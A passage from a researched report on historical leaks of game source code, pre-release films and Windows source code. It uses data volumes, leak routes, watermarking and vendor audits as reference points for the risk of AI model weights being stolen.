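The thieves claimed to have taken 780 GB, including code for FIFA and for Frostbite, the software behind many of EA's games. EA confirmed only that they had taken a "limited amount" of source code, according to UC Today's *EA hack via Slack employee impersonation*. Both statements could be true, since a publisher of EA's size has far more than 780 GB. The thieves put a large collection of files online that summer, which makes their claim more credible, but EA has not confirmed a total.

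If the claim is right, they took about four fifths as much data as Kimi K2's files contain. The $10 they paid is far less than the bribes in the previous section, though it doesn't include the thieves' time or any other cookies they bought that did not work.

### Rockstar in 2022

The Rockstar theft has the best court evidence. In 2023 a London jury found that Arion Kurtaj, a member of Lapsus$, had carried it out at the age of 17. Insurance Journal (2023) carries Bloomberg's detailed report on the trial.

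Kurtaj was already on bail for earlier attacks. Police had taken his computer, and had moved him to a budget hotel because rival hackers had threatened him. Martin (2026), in *‘Grand Theft Auto VI’ hacker sentenced to seven years*, reports that Kurtaj used an Amazon Fire Stick, a small device for watching online video, plugged into the hotel television. It let him connect to cloud computing services, according to TechRadar's *Teenager involved with hack which led to GTA 6 leak, court finds*. A thief who rents a computer in the cloud can store large stolen files there, so he needs very little equipment of his own.

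Prosecutors said the attackers got into Rockstar's systems on 16 September 2022 by posing as an employee or contractor who had lost or forgotten a password. They first tried a former employee's credentials, which failed, and then got in through a contractor's account. Once inside, they used the former employee's credentials to open a part of the system connected with game development, so those credentials seem to have been disabled for the initial login but not for every internal system.

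The next day Kurtaj downloaded videos, design documents and source code for the next Grand Theft Auto game. He published some of the material on a fan forum and wrote to the whole company on Slack, "I am not a Rockstar employee, I am an attacker." In the message he threatened to release the source code, as Reuters' *Teen hacked Uber, Revolut and Grand Theft Auto maker, London court hears* (2023) also reports. Rockstar had cut off his access by 19 September. The intrusion lasted about three days, and nothing in the trial reports suggests that the company noticed it before he announced it.

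The stolen files included 90 videos, according to The Straits Times' *British hacker who leaked Grand Theft Auto VI footage*. Engadget's *GTA 6 hacker pleads guilty to stealing and leaking gameplay footage* gives their total length as almost an hour. An hour of video usually takes up a few gigabytes, and the reports don't give the size of the code. The Rockstar theft therefore shows almost nothing about moving large amounts of data, though it is strong evidence of how quickly a thief can reach a studio's most closely guarded project.

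Estimates of the cost vary. In 2023 the chief legal officer of Take-Two Interactive, Rockstar's parent company, testified that it had spent more than $1.5 million on lawyers and communications firms and more than $2 million on other outside companies. Engadget reports that Rockstar put the cost at $5 million plus thousands of hours of work. At the sentencing in 2026 the judge spoke of $1.5 million, which matches only the amount for lawyers and communications firms in the testimony.

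Kurtaj was too unwell to stand trial in 2023, so the jury did not decide whether he had meant to commit a crime, and a judge sent him to a secure hospital. Doctors later found him fit for trial. He pleaded guilty in November 2026, received a seven-year sentence and was released the same day because of the time he had already spent in custody. Kwai reports in *Hacker who leaked Grand Theft Auto VI clips pleads guilty to cybercrimes* that prosecutors thought he wanted both money and notoriety.

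### Insomniac and Game Freak

On 12 December 2023 an extortion group called Rhysida announced that it had stolen files from Insomniac Games, a Sony-owned studio that makes Spider-Man and other Marvel games. The group wanted 50 bitcoin, worth about $2 million, within a week. Insomniac did not pay, and the group then published 1.67 TB of data in more than 1.3 million files, including material from an unreleased Wolverine game, internal messages and scans of employees' passports.

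Insomniac confirmed the theft and later told staff by letter that the intrusion happened in late November. It has not said how the thieves got in. Rhysida claimed it took less than half an hour to gain administrator control of the network, but nobody has confirmed this.

The Insomniac case is much better evidence of a terabyte-sized theft than any earlier case, because downloaders could measure the published files. They are 1.7 times as large as Kimi K2's files and about five sixths the size of the 16-bit version of Mistral Large 4. A thief who could copy this much data out of Insomniac could have copied out a trillion-parameter model stored at 8 bits. We can't tell from this case whether an AI company would have noticed the theft, because Insomniac has not explained what its monitoring recorded.

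In October 2024 Game Freak, the Japanese studio that develops the Pokémon games, said that an intruder had got into a server in August and taken 2,606 entries with names and email addresses of current and former workers. Within days, people were sharing source code for older Pokémon games, unused designs and plans for future games. The leaker claimed to have about 1 TB of data, but Game Freak's statement covered only the personal data, so that figure is unconfirmed.

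### What leaked from Rockstar in 2026

Rockstar lost data at least twice more before Grand Theft Auto VI came out on 19 November 2026, and some reports have mixed up the incidents.

In April the extortion group ShinyHunters claimed to have stolen data from Rockstar. Rockstar acknowledged a breach at an outside company, according to GamesRadar+'s *Police arrest "one of the alleged leaders" of group behind Rockstar hack*, and the published material apparently showed how much money the online version of Grand Theft Auto V earns. 24tv.ua's *В Амстердамі схопили 24-річного ватажка хакерів, які зламали Rockstar заради GTA 6* says the thieves took about 80 million files. That figure may count database records instead, and either way it doesn't show how much data they took. The article also blames the group for the leaks of Grand Theft Auto VI, though nobody has established that connection. Dutch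 police arrested an alleged leader of ShinyHunters in September, but the group denied that he had anything to do with it.

The second leak began in August, when someone called Cyberleek published scenes and maps from the new game. Scribner's *The "Grand Theft Auto VI" leak is speeding ahead* (2026) reports that by 21 August many people believed the leaker had the whole game. Cyberleek said they had a playable build. That would be a far bigger loss than a set of videos, but the Los Angeles Times' *What to know about the big 'Grand Theft Auto' leaks* (2026) presents it only as a claim.

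Rockstar confirmed that gameplay videos had leaked, and called the leak "heartbreaking for our team" in a statement quoted in The Morning Hustle's *Rockstar Finally Responds To Massive GTA 6 Game Leaks*. It did not confirm that anyone had a build. Take-Two asked a New York court for subpoenas to make Microsoft, Discord, X and Google identify the people behind the accounts. Another video, in October, revealed parts of the game's story. It is not publicly known whether Cyberleek broke in, had help from an employee, or got the material from an outside firm.

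Engadget also mentions reports from shortly before the release that people could read the download code printed inside the boxed version by shining a torch into the box.

### How the thefts changed

| Case | Route | Claimed volume | Published or confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valve, 2003 | Disputed | – | Source code, size unknown |
| Nintendo, 2018–2020 | Intrusions into development servers, partly with stolen credentials | – | Code and documents, total unknown |
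| CD Projekt Red, 2021 | Not disclosed | More than 350 GB | Theft confirmed, but no volume |
| Electronic Arts, 2021 | Bought cookie, then IT support | 780 GB | A "limited amount" of code |
| Rockstar, 2022 | Deception, then a contractor's account | – | 90 videos and some source code |
| Insomniac, 2023 | Not disclosed | 1.67 TB | 1.67 TB published |
| Game Freak, 2024 | Not disclosed | About 1 TB | 2,606 personal entries |
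| Rockstar, April 2026 | An outside company | About 80 million files | Business data, volume unknown |
| Rockstar, August 2026 | Unknown | A playable build | Gameplay videos |

The amount of data stolen grew partly because games got bigger. *Half-Life 2* fit on five CDs, or at most about 3.5 GB, while Insomniac's *Spider-Man 2* takes up close to 100 GB on a console. Thieves also became less selective. Gembe was after one game, whereas Rhysida took passports and office messages along with the game files, since personal data puts extra pressure on a victim to pay.

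The intruder at Valve read the email of the company's head. At EA and Rockstar the thieves used company chat, where they could talk to employees as well as read what they had written. By 2026 the weak point could be an outside company that held Rockstar's data.

Money mostly replaced curiosity as the motive. Cyberleek described the leak as a protest and demanded that Rockstar sell the game on a disc and let people play it offline. The same site asked for cryptocurrency donations. There is no public evidence of a ransom demand to Game Freak.

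Most of these thieves contacted the company or published the files, which is how the public, and often the owner, learned of the theft. The clearest case of an owner noticing first is Nintendo, which discovered Clark after about two months.

### What studios changed, and what it cost them

CD Projekt Red gave the most specific account of its security changes. It said in June 2021 that it had redesigned its core network, replaced its remote-access system, cut the number of accounts with special privileges, and added monitoring and security staff. The attack had already kept many developers from using their work computers properly for about two weeks, according to Bloomberg, and led the studio to postpone a major update to *Cyberpunk 2077* by about a month.

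Rockstar went further and called its developers back to the office five days a week in 2024, citing security and productivity. A British union objected that staff had arranged their lives around remote work. The measure makes sense as a response to the 2022 theft, when a stranger in a hotel room could pass for a remote worker, but it doesn't protect data held by an outside company or stop an employee in the office from copying files.

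The August 2026 leak happened despite the ban. Without knowing how Cyberleek got the videos, nobody can say whether the ban failed or did not cover that route. Either way, requiring daily attendance limits a studio to hiring people who live nearby or are willing to move.

Rockstar also dismissed more than 30 employees in late 2025, saying they had discussed confidential information in a public forum. Their union said the company was punishing them for organising, so the dismissals may not have been a security measure.

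The leaks do not seem to have hurt sales much. The Straits Times reports that Grand Theft Auto VI brought in $3.79 billion on its first day. Most players still want to buy the finished game, so a studio can survive a leak shortly before release. It therefore has less reason than an AI company to accept security measures that slow down its staff.

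## Films and television leaked by vendors, reviewers and disc plants

Like a chip designer, a film studio usually has to give copies of its product to outsiders to finish or sell it. Sony's leaked films came from the studio's own network, but in many other leaks the copy came from a vendor, a disc plant, or someone who had received the film to review it or vote on an award.

### Who holds a complete copy

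Editors assemble the filmed scenes into a work print, an unfinished version with temporary sound and missing effects. Effects companies usually need only the shots they are working on. Sound editors and dubbing studios need the whole film, because every footstep and line has to match the picture, but they can work from a blurry copy. A disc plant needs the finished film at full quality. Critics and award voters get preview copies called screeners, which have to be complete and pleasant to watch.

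| Stage | What outsiders usually hold | Documented leak |
|---|---|---|
| Editing and visual effects | Individual shots, sometimes a work print | *X-Men Origins: Wolverine*, 2009 (exact source unknown) |
| Sound | The whole film or episode, often at low quality | *Orange Is the New Black*, 2017 |
| Dubbing and subtitling | The whole film or episode, often at low quality | Netflix titles, 2024 |
| Distribution | The finished film | *The Expendables 3*, 2014 (exact source unclear) |
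| Preparation for a foreign broadcaster | The finished episode | *Game of Thrones*, 2017 |
| Disc pressing | The finished film at full quality | *Spider-Man: No Way Home*, 2022 |
| Reviews and awards | The whole film, often with marks | *The Hateful Eight*, 2015 |

The files sent to cinemas can be hundreds of gigabytes, but a watchable copy needs only a few. Shrinking a 200 GB film to 5 GB makes it 40 times smaller, compared with eight or nine times for Mistral Large 4. Film leaks are therefore weak evidence about moving terabytes, but much better evidence of what happens when many outsiders hold a complete copy.

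### Leaks of unfinished films and episodes

In March 2009, a New Yorker called Gilberto Sanchez uploaded a work print of *Wolverine* about a month before the film opened (TheWrap's *‘Wolverine’ Pirate Gets 1 Year in Prison*). CBR reports that he said he had bought the copy for $5 on a street corner. Fox, the film's studio, quickly had the file removed, but other people had already copied it. According to *Pirate Who Leaked X-MEN ORIGINS*, people downloaded the film more than 4 million times before it reached cinemas, and the original source of the leak has never become public.

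The work print showed the name of Rising Sun Pictures, an Australian effects company, which said it had worked on individual sequences and had never had the whole film. Fox said at the time that it put forensic marks in its films. Either the marks did not identify the source or Fox did not disclose the result.

The leak of *Orange Is the New Black*, a Netflix series, began with an old computer at Larson Studios, a small sound company in Hollywood. CIO Dive reports that an extortion group called The Dark Overlord had been searching the internet for PCs running outdated versions of Windows and apparently found Larson by chance. The group texted Larson's owners two days before Christmas 2016. On Christmas Day the company discovered that someone had deleted the data on its server and called the FBI, according to a trade article on the mailing list BreachExchange.

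Larson paid the 50 bitcoin the group demanded, then worth about $50,000 (CyberScoop). The group also asked Netflix for money, and when Netflix refused, the group published the episodes more than a month before the premiere. In TheWrap's *Dark Overlord Hackers*, the group said it had leaked them to punish Larson for talking to the FBI.

The thieves had held the episodes for about four months by then. They had only the first 10 of the season's 13 (Fortune, 2017), perhaps because Larson had not yet received the rest. They also claimed to have dozens of titles from Netflix, CBS, Disney and other companies (Huddleston, 2017). Nobody has confirmed that number, but it is plausible because Netflix said several major television studios used the vendor.

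Iyuno, which dubs and subtitles films, is a much bigger company, with 67 offices in 34 countries. On 9 August 2024 it confirmed that someone had gained access to clients' confidential material. Cartoon Brew lists the second season of *Arcane* and the films *Spellbound* and *Plankton: The Movie* among the leaked Netflix titles. Episodes from other distributors leaked too. Trend Micro's *Monthly Data Breach Alert* (2024) also lists the fifth season of *Stranger Things*. That season was still filming, so the thief is unlikely to have had finished episodes.

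Iyuno did not explain in its statement how the intruder got in. Translation has to start early for a series to come out in many languages on the same day. Travis Doering, a commentator quoted in What's on Netflix's *Netflix “Aggressively Taking Action” Against Leaks As Source Is Revealed*, said companies like Iyuno sometimes receive work prints a year before release.

### Leaks of finished films and episodes

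A good-quality copy of *The Expendables 3* appeared online in July 2014, about three weeks before the film opened. British police arrested two men that November on suspicion of taking it from a cloud storage system. It is unclear whether that system belonged to the distributor or to one of its contractors.

In the summer of 2017, HBO lost control of *Game of Thrones* material in three ways. On 4 August an episode appeared online three days early, with a visible mark naming Star India, HBO's broadcasting partner in India. Prime Focus Technologies, which prepared the episodes for Star India, searched its system logs and filed a complaint two days later, and police arrested four people on 14 August (Post Magazine's *Prime Focus Technologies responds to Game of Thrones leak*). Three were current Prime Focus employees and one was a former employee, according to TBI Vision's *Arrests over Game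 of Thrones leaks* (2017).

The second loss came from HBO's own network. US prosecutors later charged Behzad Mesri, an Iranian, with taking over employees' remote-access accounts, beginning in May. They said he copied unaired episodes of several series, *Game of Thrones* scripts and an employee's emails. The hackers demanded $6 million and claimed to have 1.5 TB of data, which would be three quarters of the size of the 16-bit version of Mistral Large 4. HBO did not confirm the amount of data, and the hackers published far less.

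The third was an accident in which HBO's services in Spain and the Nordic countries briefly showed another episode several days early. HBO blamed a vendor. Amazon seems to have made a similar mistake in August 2026. *Film Buyers Fuming Over "Mutiny" Leak* (Franklin, 2026) reports that the complete film *Mutiny* was on Prime Video for at least several hours, days before it was due in cinemas.

The theft in Memphis required no computer skills. Steven Hale worked for a company that made and distributed discs, and from about February 2021 to March 2022 he stole discs of films that were not yet on sale and sold them online, according to the US Department of Justice. Someone copied *Spider-Man: No Way Home* from one of his discs, and the film was on the internet more than a month before its official disc release. The department says people downloaded it tens of millions of times.

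Hale agreed to return about 1,160 discs. If he took them all in that period, he averaged nearly three a day. The public did not learn the source of the *Spider-Man* leak until 2025 (TorrentFreak's *Employee Who Leaked ‘Spider-Man’ Blu-ray Sentenced to Nearly 5 Years Prison*). A disc plant stamps many identical discs from one master, so a leaked disc normally has no individual mark to trace. The investigation began with a referral from the film industry's anti-piracy alliance (Piracy Monitor's *Former employee at Memphis replication facility sentenced for pre-release DVD piracy*). Hale received 21 months for the copyright crimes, to run concurrently with a longer sentence for an unrelated firearm offence.

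### The Legend of Aang in 2026

*The Legend of Aang: The Last Airbender*, an animated Paramount film, leaked in April 2026, six months before its planned release. On 12 April someone posted two short clips on X and claimed that Nickelodeon had emailed him the film by accident (The Tab's *Investigation starts into how the Avatar the Last Airbender movie leaked* (2026)). He later said that a friend from his hacker days had sent it (Wilding's *Paramount Is Now Investigating How Avatar, Legend of Aang* (2026)).

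His copy was a recording of the film, so some protection had probably stopped people from downloading the original file. The next day a different account posted what seemed to be a high-quality copy of the whole film. The two copies may have come from different sources.

Anonymous sources told The Hollywood Reporter that Paramount had ruled out a weakness in its own systems. Flying Bark, one of the companies that made *The Legend of Aang*, said the leak did not come from there (Telegraph India's *Paramount investigates ‘The Legend Of Aang’*). Wilding calls the leak "a full-blown hack", but a high-quality file could equally have come from a vendor's employee.

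### Andy Baio's counts of leaked screeners

Andy Baio, an American writer and programmer, began tracking leaks of Oscar-nominated films in 2003. His counts are the best long-run data on any kind of film leak. Techdirt's *Analysis Of Pirated Oscar Movies Shows They're Almost All Available... In HD* (2015) and *Pirating the 2011 Oscars* quote his earlier figures. TorrentFreak's *Oscars Screener Leaks Drop to All-Time Low* and *Pirated Oscar Screeners Have Become a Rare Breed* include the later ones.

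| Year of the awards | Nominated films that leaked as screeners | When Baio counted |
|---|---|---|
| 2003–2004 | Up to 89 percent | Not given |
| 2007 | 29 films | Oscar night |
| 2010 | 41 percent | Nomination day |
| 2011 | 38 percent | Nomination day |
| 2015 | 33 percent | January |
| 2019 | 7 films | Oscar night |
| 2021 | Under 10 percent | Not given |
| 2022 | 3 films | February |

The counting dates differ, so small changes between rows mean little, but the long decline is clear. By 2012 Baio thought the studios seemed "to be winning the battle to stop screener leaks" (quoted in Silicon Florist, 2012).

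Baio was less encouraging three years later, when 34 of the 36 nominated films had already leaked in some form. He found that 44 percent had leaked in high quality from a source other than screeners or normal retail releases, according to Candler Blog's *Pirating the 2015 Oscars* (2015). Of one voter's 68 screeners, 59 were ordinary DVDs, and pirates could often get a sharper copy elsewhere. Six Colors' *Pirating the 2015 Oscars* reports that Baio suspected sources "anywhere from mastering studios to the mailroom".

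In most later years, high-quality copies of around 90 percent or more of the nominees were available before the awards. That count includes films already on sale or on streaming services, so it does not show that early leaks stayed at that level. The fall in screener leaks is hard to credit to security, because studios had started to release films at home much sooner, and pirates have no reason to release a screener when a better copy is already available.

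The number of leaked screeners also depends on a few groups of pirates. By mid-January 2020 it had climbed back to 16 (The Next Web's *Oscar-nominated ‘1917’ leaks in massive screener dump* (2020)), although that count may include films without nominations. A group called EVO released more screeners than anyone else in 2020 and 2021. Its releases stopped in November 2022, and Portuguese police later announced the arrest of its suspected leader.

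No notable screener leaked for about a year after EVO stopped, according to TorrentFreak's *Are Pirated Movie Screeners Off Limits Since the EVO Bust?*. The arrest is a good explanation for the sudden halt, but not for the decline over the previous decade. The lull ended when two screeners leaked within minutes of each other, including one of *September 5*, which premiered in August 2024 (TorrentFreak).

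### How forensic watermarks work

A visible watermark can be as simple as the recipient's name across the picture. A forensic watermark is a hidden pattern. The studio keeps a list of who received which pattern and checks a leaked copy against it.

A studio can create the patterns by preparing two versions of each short segment, with differences too small for a viewer to notice. Each recipient gets a different sequence of the two versions. With *n* segments, the studio can distinguish 2^n copies, so 20 segments are enough for 1,048,576 copies. If the studio repeats the sequence throughout the film, it can trace a long excerpt as well as a full copy.

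The differences between copies can be in the picture or the sound. Fuller and Mazurov's *A Counter-Forensic Audit Trail* examines patents held by Deluxe, a company that makes screeners. One method enlarges the image slightly so that its edges move, and another mutes tiny fragments of the soundtrack. Deluxe made the leaked screener of *The Hateful Eight*, but it is not publicly known which method it used for that disc.

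The film appeared online on 20 December 2015. Two days later, The Hollywood Reporter wrote that the FBI had linked the copy to a disc meant for the co-head of a production company, who said he had never seen the disc. The watermark identified the intended recipient, but anyone who handled the disc on the way could have copied it. In the BBC's *How the Oscars became high season for film piracy*, the founder of TorrentFreak says he thinks award voters are probably not the main source of leaks, because many other people have access to discs and online screeners.

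Watermarks have sometimes identified the source of a leak. In 2004 they helped to show that Carmine Caridi, an actor who voted in the Oscars, had passed his screeners to a man who copied them. The Academy, which awards the Oscars, expelled him.

The evidence that watermarks prevent leaks is weaker. After the leaked copy of *The Hateful Eight* was traced, Hive-CM8, which had released it, apologised and dropped its plan to publish up to 40 screeners. That may have kept some films offline. But the group said it regretted the film's unexpected popularity and did not say it feared being caught, and TorrentFreak still attributed most screener leaks in the years before 2019 to it. Baio thought in 2011 that watermarks and prosecutions had "almost certainly contributed to the decline", which is reasonable, but their effect is hard to separate from that of the other causes.

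A forensic watermark is also useful only if the owner obtains the leaked copy. That is easy with a film on a pirate site, but would be much harder with model weights that a thief runs in private.

### Working copies, streaming and audits

Studios often give vendors low-quality working copies. The Netflix episodes that leaked in 2024 had time codes and notices such as "Property of Netflix", and some lacked effects and sound, according to heise online's *Data leak*. These features made the stolen copies less enjoyable and helped people guess what kind of company had lost them. They did not prevent the leak, and millions of people downloaded the *Wolverine* work print even though it was unfinished.

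Giving a vendor only part of a film is stronger protection. A thief who breaks into an effects company that has 50 shots can't leak the whole film. This approach doesn't work for dubbing or award voting, which require the complete film, though a studio can still send out a series a few episodes at a time. The three episodes missing from what The Dark Overlord stole suggest that this can limit the damage, even if nobody planned it as a security measure.

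With streaming, there are no discs to steal from the post, and a studio can see who has watched a film and cancel a viewer's access. The Academy stopped sending discs in 2021. EVO told TorrentFreak that digital screeners were "indeed easy to leak", and had already published copies of streamed festival screeners in 2020 (TorrentFreak's *Pirated Screeners of ‘Falling’ and ‘My Salinger Year’ Leak Online Early*). Streaming probably prevented some disc thefts, but screeners kept leaking until EVO stopped.

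The industry's main system for checking vendors is the Trusted Partner Network, which Hollywood's trade association helped to launch in 2018. Vendors answer a questionnaire about their security and can then have an approved outside assessor check the answers. Each studio sees the results and decides whether to send the vendor its films, as the network itself does not pass or fail vendors. Sharing the results saves a vendor with many clients from a separate audit for each one.

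An audit might well have prevented the theft from Larson, which happened before the network existed, because an assessor should find an outdated computer that strangers can reach from the internet. A fair test of the audits would compare how often assessed and unassessed vendors leak, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison. Netflix called Iyuno a "Preferred Fulfillment Partner", but that programme mainly rates the quality and punctuality of a vendor's work, so the leak is little evidence for or against security audits.

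Audits are less likely to stop employees who misuse access they need for their work, as the four people arrested over *Game of Thrones* allegedly did. The industry's guidelines for disc plants also cover searches of staff as they leave. It is not publicly known whether the Memphis plant searched its employees, or how Hale got more than a thousand discs out of the building.

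## Windows source code leaked through licensees and partners

Some of Microsoft's partners had source code for Windows, the company's main product, for years, whereas a vendor that dubs a film usually needs its copy for a few months. Windows code leaked in 2004, 2017 and 2020. The evidence in the 2004 case points to a partner's computer, and the 2017 files came from a programme for partners. Nobody has publicly traced the code that leaked in 2020.

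The largest Windows leak was a collection of about 43 GB, less than a twentieth of the size of Kimi K2's files. Like the film leaks, the Windows leaks are mainly evidence of how much control an owner keeps after giving out copies.

### Why Microsoft shared its code

Most customers get Windows only as a finished program, which a computer can run but people can't easily read. Some outsiders had reasons to want the source code too.

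Mainsoft, a Californian software company, needed the Windows source code to build MainWin, which converted Windows applications to run on Unix, a rival family of operating systems. eWeek's *Windows Source Leak Traces Back to Mainsoft* (2004) reports that Mainsoft said it had put millions of lines of unchanged Windows code into MainWin. Mainsoft had been a Microsoft partner since 1994, and in March 2000 it extended its agreement to cover Windows 2000. Microsoft also benefited, because it hired Mainsoft to make Unix versions of Internet Explorer and Windows Media Player.

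When a hardware maker's driver crashes, its engineers can find the fault more easily if they can read the Windows code the driver interacts with. BornCity describes Microsoft's code sharing with partners and customers as a way to support this kind of debugging. Universities wanted the code for research and for teaching how operating systems work.

Governments wanted to check Windows for back doors, which are hidden ways into a system. The director of Atlas, a Russian organisation that signed an agreement with Microsoft, said Russian authorities had been less willing to use the company's products without access to the source code (Microsoft, 2003). Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Opens Source Code to Some Governments* (2003) notes that many people saw Microsoft's offer to let governments inspect the code as an attempt to slow the spread of open-source software, which anyone can inspect.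 Both explanations are plausible, since a government that couldn't inspect Windows had a reason to choose a competitor.

### The terms of access

In 2001, Microsoft launched the Shared Source Initiative, a set of licences whose terms varied by product and recipient. Large customers could generally read Windows code but not change it, while device makers could modify parts of Windows CE, a version for small devices. *Experts Ponder Fallout From Windows Code Theft* (Fisher, 2004) describes the partners' licence agreements as strict. A strict licence lets Microsoft sue a partner that passes the code on, but it doesn't alert Microsoft when someone makes a copy.

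The Government Security Program, which began in January 2003, gave governments less freedom with the code. Joining cost nothing. Participants could read the code of Windows 2000, Windows XP and Windows Server 2003 with an online tool, and could also spend a week or two at Microsoft's headquarters. NATO and Russia were among the first to join.

The programme still exists. According to Microsoft's *Program Overview*, a participant must be able to protect confidential information, and an agency that sponsors another is responsible for the sponsored agency's compliance with the contract. Officials can search and read selected code through a web portal but cannot change it.

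Inspectors can examine the code more closely at one of Microsoft's Transparency Centers. Microsoft's *Transparency Centers* lists sites in the United States, Belgium, Singapore, Brazil and China, though the later *Government Security Program* page mentions only four. Visitors work on a private network with eight computers for up to two weeks, and Microsoft has to approve any tools they bring. They can turn parts of the code into working programs, and they can compare program files with those Microsoft ships to check that it isn't showing them clean code and selling something else.

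Microsoft runs the portal and the centres, so it can record who opens which files and can withdraw access. An official could still photograph the screen, as happened with TSMC's secrets. At 50 lines per photograph, copying the 13.5 million lines of Windows 2000 code that leaked in 2004 would take 270,000 photographs, but copying a single security component would take far fewer.

Officials can also learn from the code without copying it. Horizon Advisory's *Microsoft in China* says a Chinese testing centre with reported links to the country's foreign intelligence service has had access to Windows code since 2003. The consultancy thinks this very likely helps Chinese hackers. That is plausible, because reading code is a good way to find flaws, but the centre's access does not show that any particular attack began with someone inspecting the code.

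Microsoft opened its Beijing Transparency Center in 2016, the third of its kind according to Fortune (2016). In *New Beijing Transparency Center announced*, the company stressed that governments could review its products but not alter what customers receive. That restriction rules out tampering at the centre but doesn't stop inspectors from looking for flaws to exploit.

### Windows NT 4.0 and Windows 2000 in 2004

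On 12 February 2004 Microsoft learned that parts of the code for Windows NT 4.0 and Windows 2000 were on the internet. Fisher's sources said the code had been circulating on file-sharing networks earlier that week. The code came in two files of about 200 MB each, according to *Microsoft Tricks Hacker Into Jail* (Poulsen, 2006). Datamation gives 660 MB, which may be the size after unpacking.

It is unclear how much of Windows 2000 leaked. eWeek's *Windows Crown Jewels Leaked to the Web?* cites a count of 13.5 million leaked lines and an industry estimate of more than 35 million for the full system, which would mean at most 39 percent leaked. ITPro Today's *What the Windows Source Code Leak Means to You* cites estimates of 1 to 15 percent. The estimates may differ in how they treat comments or Mainsoft's own additions. ITPro Today had examined the Windows 2000 code but not the NT 4.0 code,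 which seems to have been more complete. Microsoft said nobody could build a running version of Windows from the leaked files, according to Directions on Microsoft (2004).

The news site BetaNews found evidence linking the leaked Windows 2000 code to Mainsoft. When a program crashes on Linux, the system can save the contents of the program's memory to a file. The leak included one such file, which suggested that it came from a computer belonging to Mainsoft's director of technology. The code also contained references to MainWin and a Mainsoft email address.

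Chris Wysopal, a security researcher, thought the only other explanation for this evidence was an elaborate attempt to frame Mainsoft. He guessed that someone had broken into a poorly secured machine. Mainsoft promised to cooperate with the investigation but did not explain the leak, and Microsoft would not comment on its source. The evidence for where the Windows 2000 files came from is strong, but the evidence for the NT 4.0 code is weaker.

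The Windows 2000 code was dated 25 July 2000. It could have left Mainsoft at any time in the next three and a half years, and there is no sign that Microsoft knew before the code appeared online.

Microsoft (2004) said its investigation had found no breach of its own network and no connection with Shared Source or the Government Security Program. That is consistent with a leak from Mainsoft, whose licence predated both programmes. Microsoft worked with the FBI, wrote to people who had downloaded the code, and arranged warnings for users who searched for it on some file-sharing networks.

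Poulsen reports that nobody was arrested for the leak itself. The only person known to have gone to prison was William Genovese, who had downloaded the code, like many others, and then offered it for sale on his website. An investigator hired by Microsoft bought a copy for $20 in February 2004. In July the investigator paid another $20, and an undercover FBI agent downloaded a second copy.

Genovese pleaded guilty to distributing a trade secret and was sentenced to 24 months in federal prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Hacker Sentenced to 24 Months in Federal Prison* (2006). The government estimated that $70,000 would be suitable compensation for Microsoft, but the judge declined to order any. Mark Rasch, a former cybercrime prosecutor, thought Genovese could have argued at trial that code already available to everyone was no longer secret.

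### Windows 10 in 2017

On 23 June 2017, *32TB of Windows 10 internal builds, core source code leak online* (Williams, 2017) reported that 32 TB of Microsoft's files were on BetaArchive, a site for people who collect old and unreleased versions of Windows. The files, which compressed to 8 TB, reportedly came from Microsoft's in-house systems. If all of the data had been secret code, the leak would have been sixteen times the size of Mistral Large 4's 16-bit version.

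Most of the 32 TB was builds, which are installable copies of Windows, rather than source code. Many of the builds had reportedly been available to collectors for months or years. BetaArchive said the folder with the source code was only 1.2 GB and contained 12 releases of 100 MB each, according to Security Affairs' *32TB of Windows 10 internal builds and portions of core source code*. The 32 TB total was therefore almost 27,000 times the size of the leaked source code.

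BetaArchive also argued that its folder was too small to contain Windows' core code. That argument is weak, because a file of about 200 MB held millions of lines of code in 2004. Better evidence is that the folder reportedly held code for basic hardware drivers and for USB and Wi-Fi connections, which a hardware maker would need. Some of it may have been sensitive, but it was far from a complete copy of Windows.

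Microsoft confirmed that the files were part of the code it shared with computer makers and other partners through a programme, but this did not reveal which partner was the source. The Hacker News (2017) speculated that a computer maker could be responsible, but nobody has publicly identified the leaker. BetaArchive removed the folder and said it would restore it only if a review found that the contents complied with the site's rules.

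The large number still spread. A day after the first report, *Windows 10 Source Code Leaked* (Morris, 2017) repeated that report's description of the files as "a massive trove", although Microsoft had confirmed the leak of only a portion of the source code. A news site overstated the loss without any extortion group making a claim.

### Windows XP and Server 2003 in 2020

In September 2020 an anonymous user called billgates3 posted a collection of about 43 GB on the message board 4chan. It was the first public leak of the Windows XP source code. The Hacker News (2020) called it the first public leak of source code for Microsoft's operating system, but Windows source code had already leaked in 2004 and 2017.

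Much of the collection was unrelated to XP. DSOGaming lists MS-DOS, several versions of Windows for small devices, and Windows NT and 2000. Tom's Hardware's *Windows XP Source Code Leaked, Posted to 4chan (Update, It Works)* reports that the collection mixed new code with code from earlier leaks. A separate archive with only XP and Server 2003 was 2.9 GB. It was much more complete than the Windows 2000 code leaked in 2004, and enthusiasts built working copies of Windows from it, although some components were missing.

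The person who posted the files, under the name billgates3, probably did not steal them. *Source Code of Windows XP, Server 2003 leaked* (Paganini, 2020) reports billgates3's claim to have spent several months collecting code that hackers had passed around privately for years. If so, Microsoft lost the XP code long before the public saw it. Microsoft said only that it was investigating, and it has not publicly named a source.

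A partner is a plausible source, because companies, universities and governments had all had some access to Windows code. But there is no evidence comparable to the Mainsoft crash file, and someone could also have taken the code from Microsoft itself.

| Leak | Size of the source code | How complete | Traced to | What happened to the leaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Two files of about 200 MB | Not enough to build Windows | Mainsoft, for the Windows 2000 code | No arrest, but a man who resold the code went to prison |
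| 2017 | 1.2 GB, according to BetaArchive | Mainly hardware-related parts | The Shared Source programme, partner unknown | Not identified |
| 2020 | 2.9 GB for XP and Server 2003, plus the 43 GB collection | Most of XP and Server 2003 | Unknown | Known only by an alias |

### What Microsoft could do after sharing a copy

Microsoft could interrupt Lapsus$ in 2022 because that theft took place in its own systems. It had no control over a computer at Mainsoft. It could end Mainsoft's licence or demand that the company delete the code, but neither would affect a copy that had already been taken.

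Supervised reading would not have been enough for Mainsoft, which had to build Windows code into its own product. A government inspector can do most of the job without taking a copy away. Hardware makers might be able to do some debugging through a portal, though it would be slower and they would need Microsoft's permission for every tool. Microsoft could also limit what each partner received, and the contents of the 2017 folder suggest that it did.

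The same choice exists for model weights. Most customers can use a model without a copy of the weights, but a cloud company that hosts the model normally needs one.

Microsoft can stop sharing information with a partner it no longer trusts, but the partner keeps any source code or other information it has already received. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025) reports that Microsoft restricted Chinese companies' access to early warnings about flaws in its products that year, after investigating a suspected leak. That programme shares warnings rather than source code.

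### Whether old code is harmless

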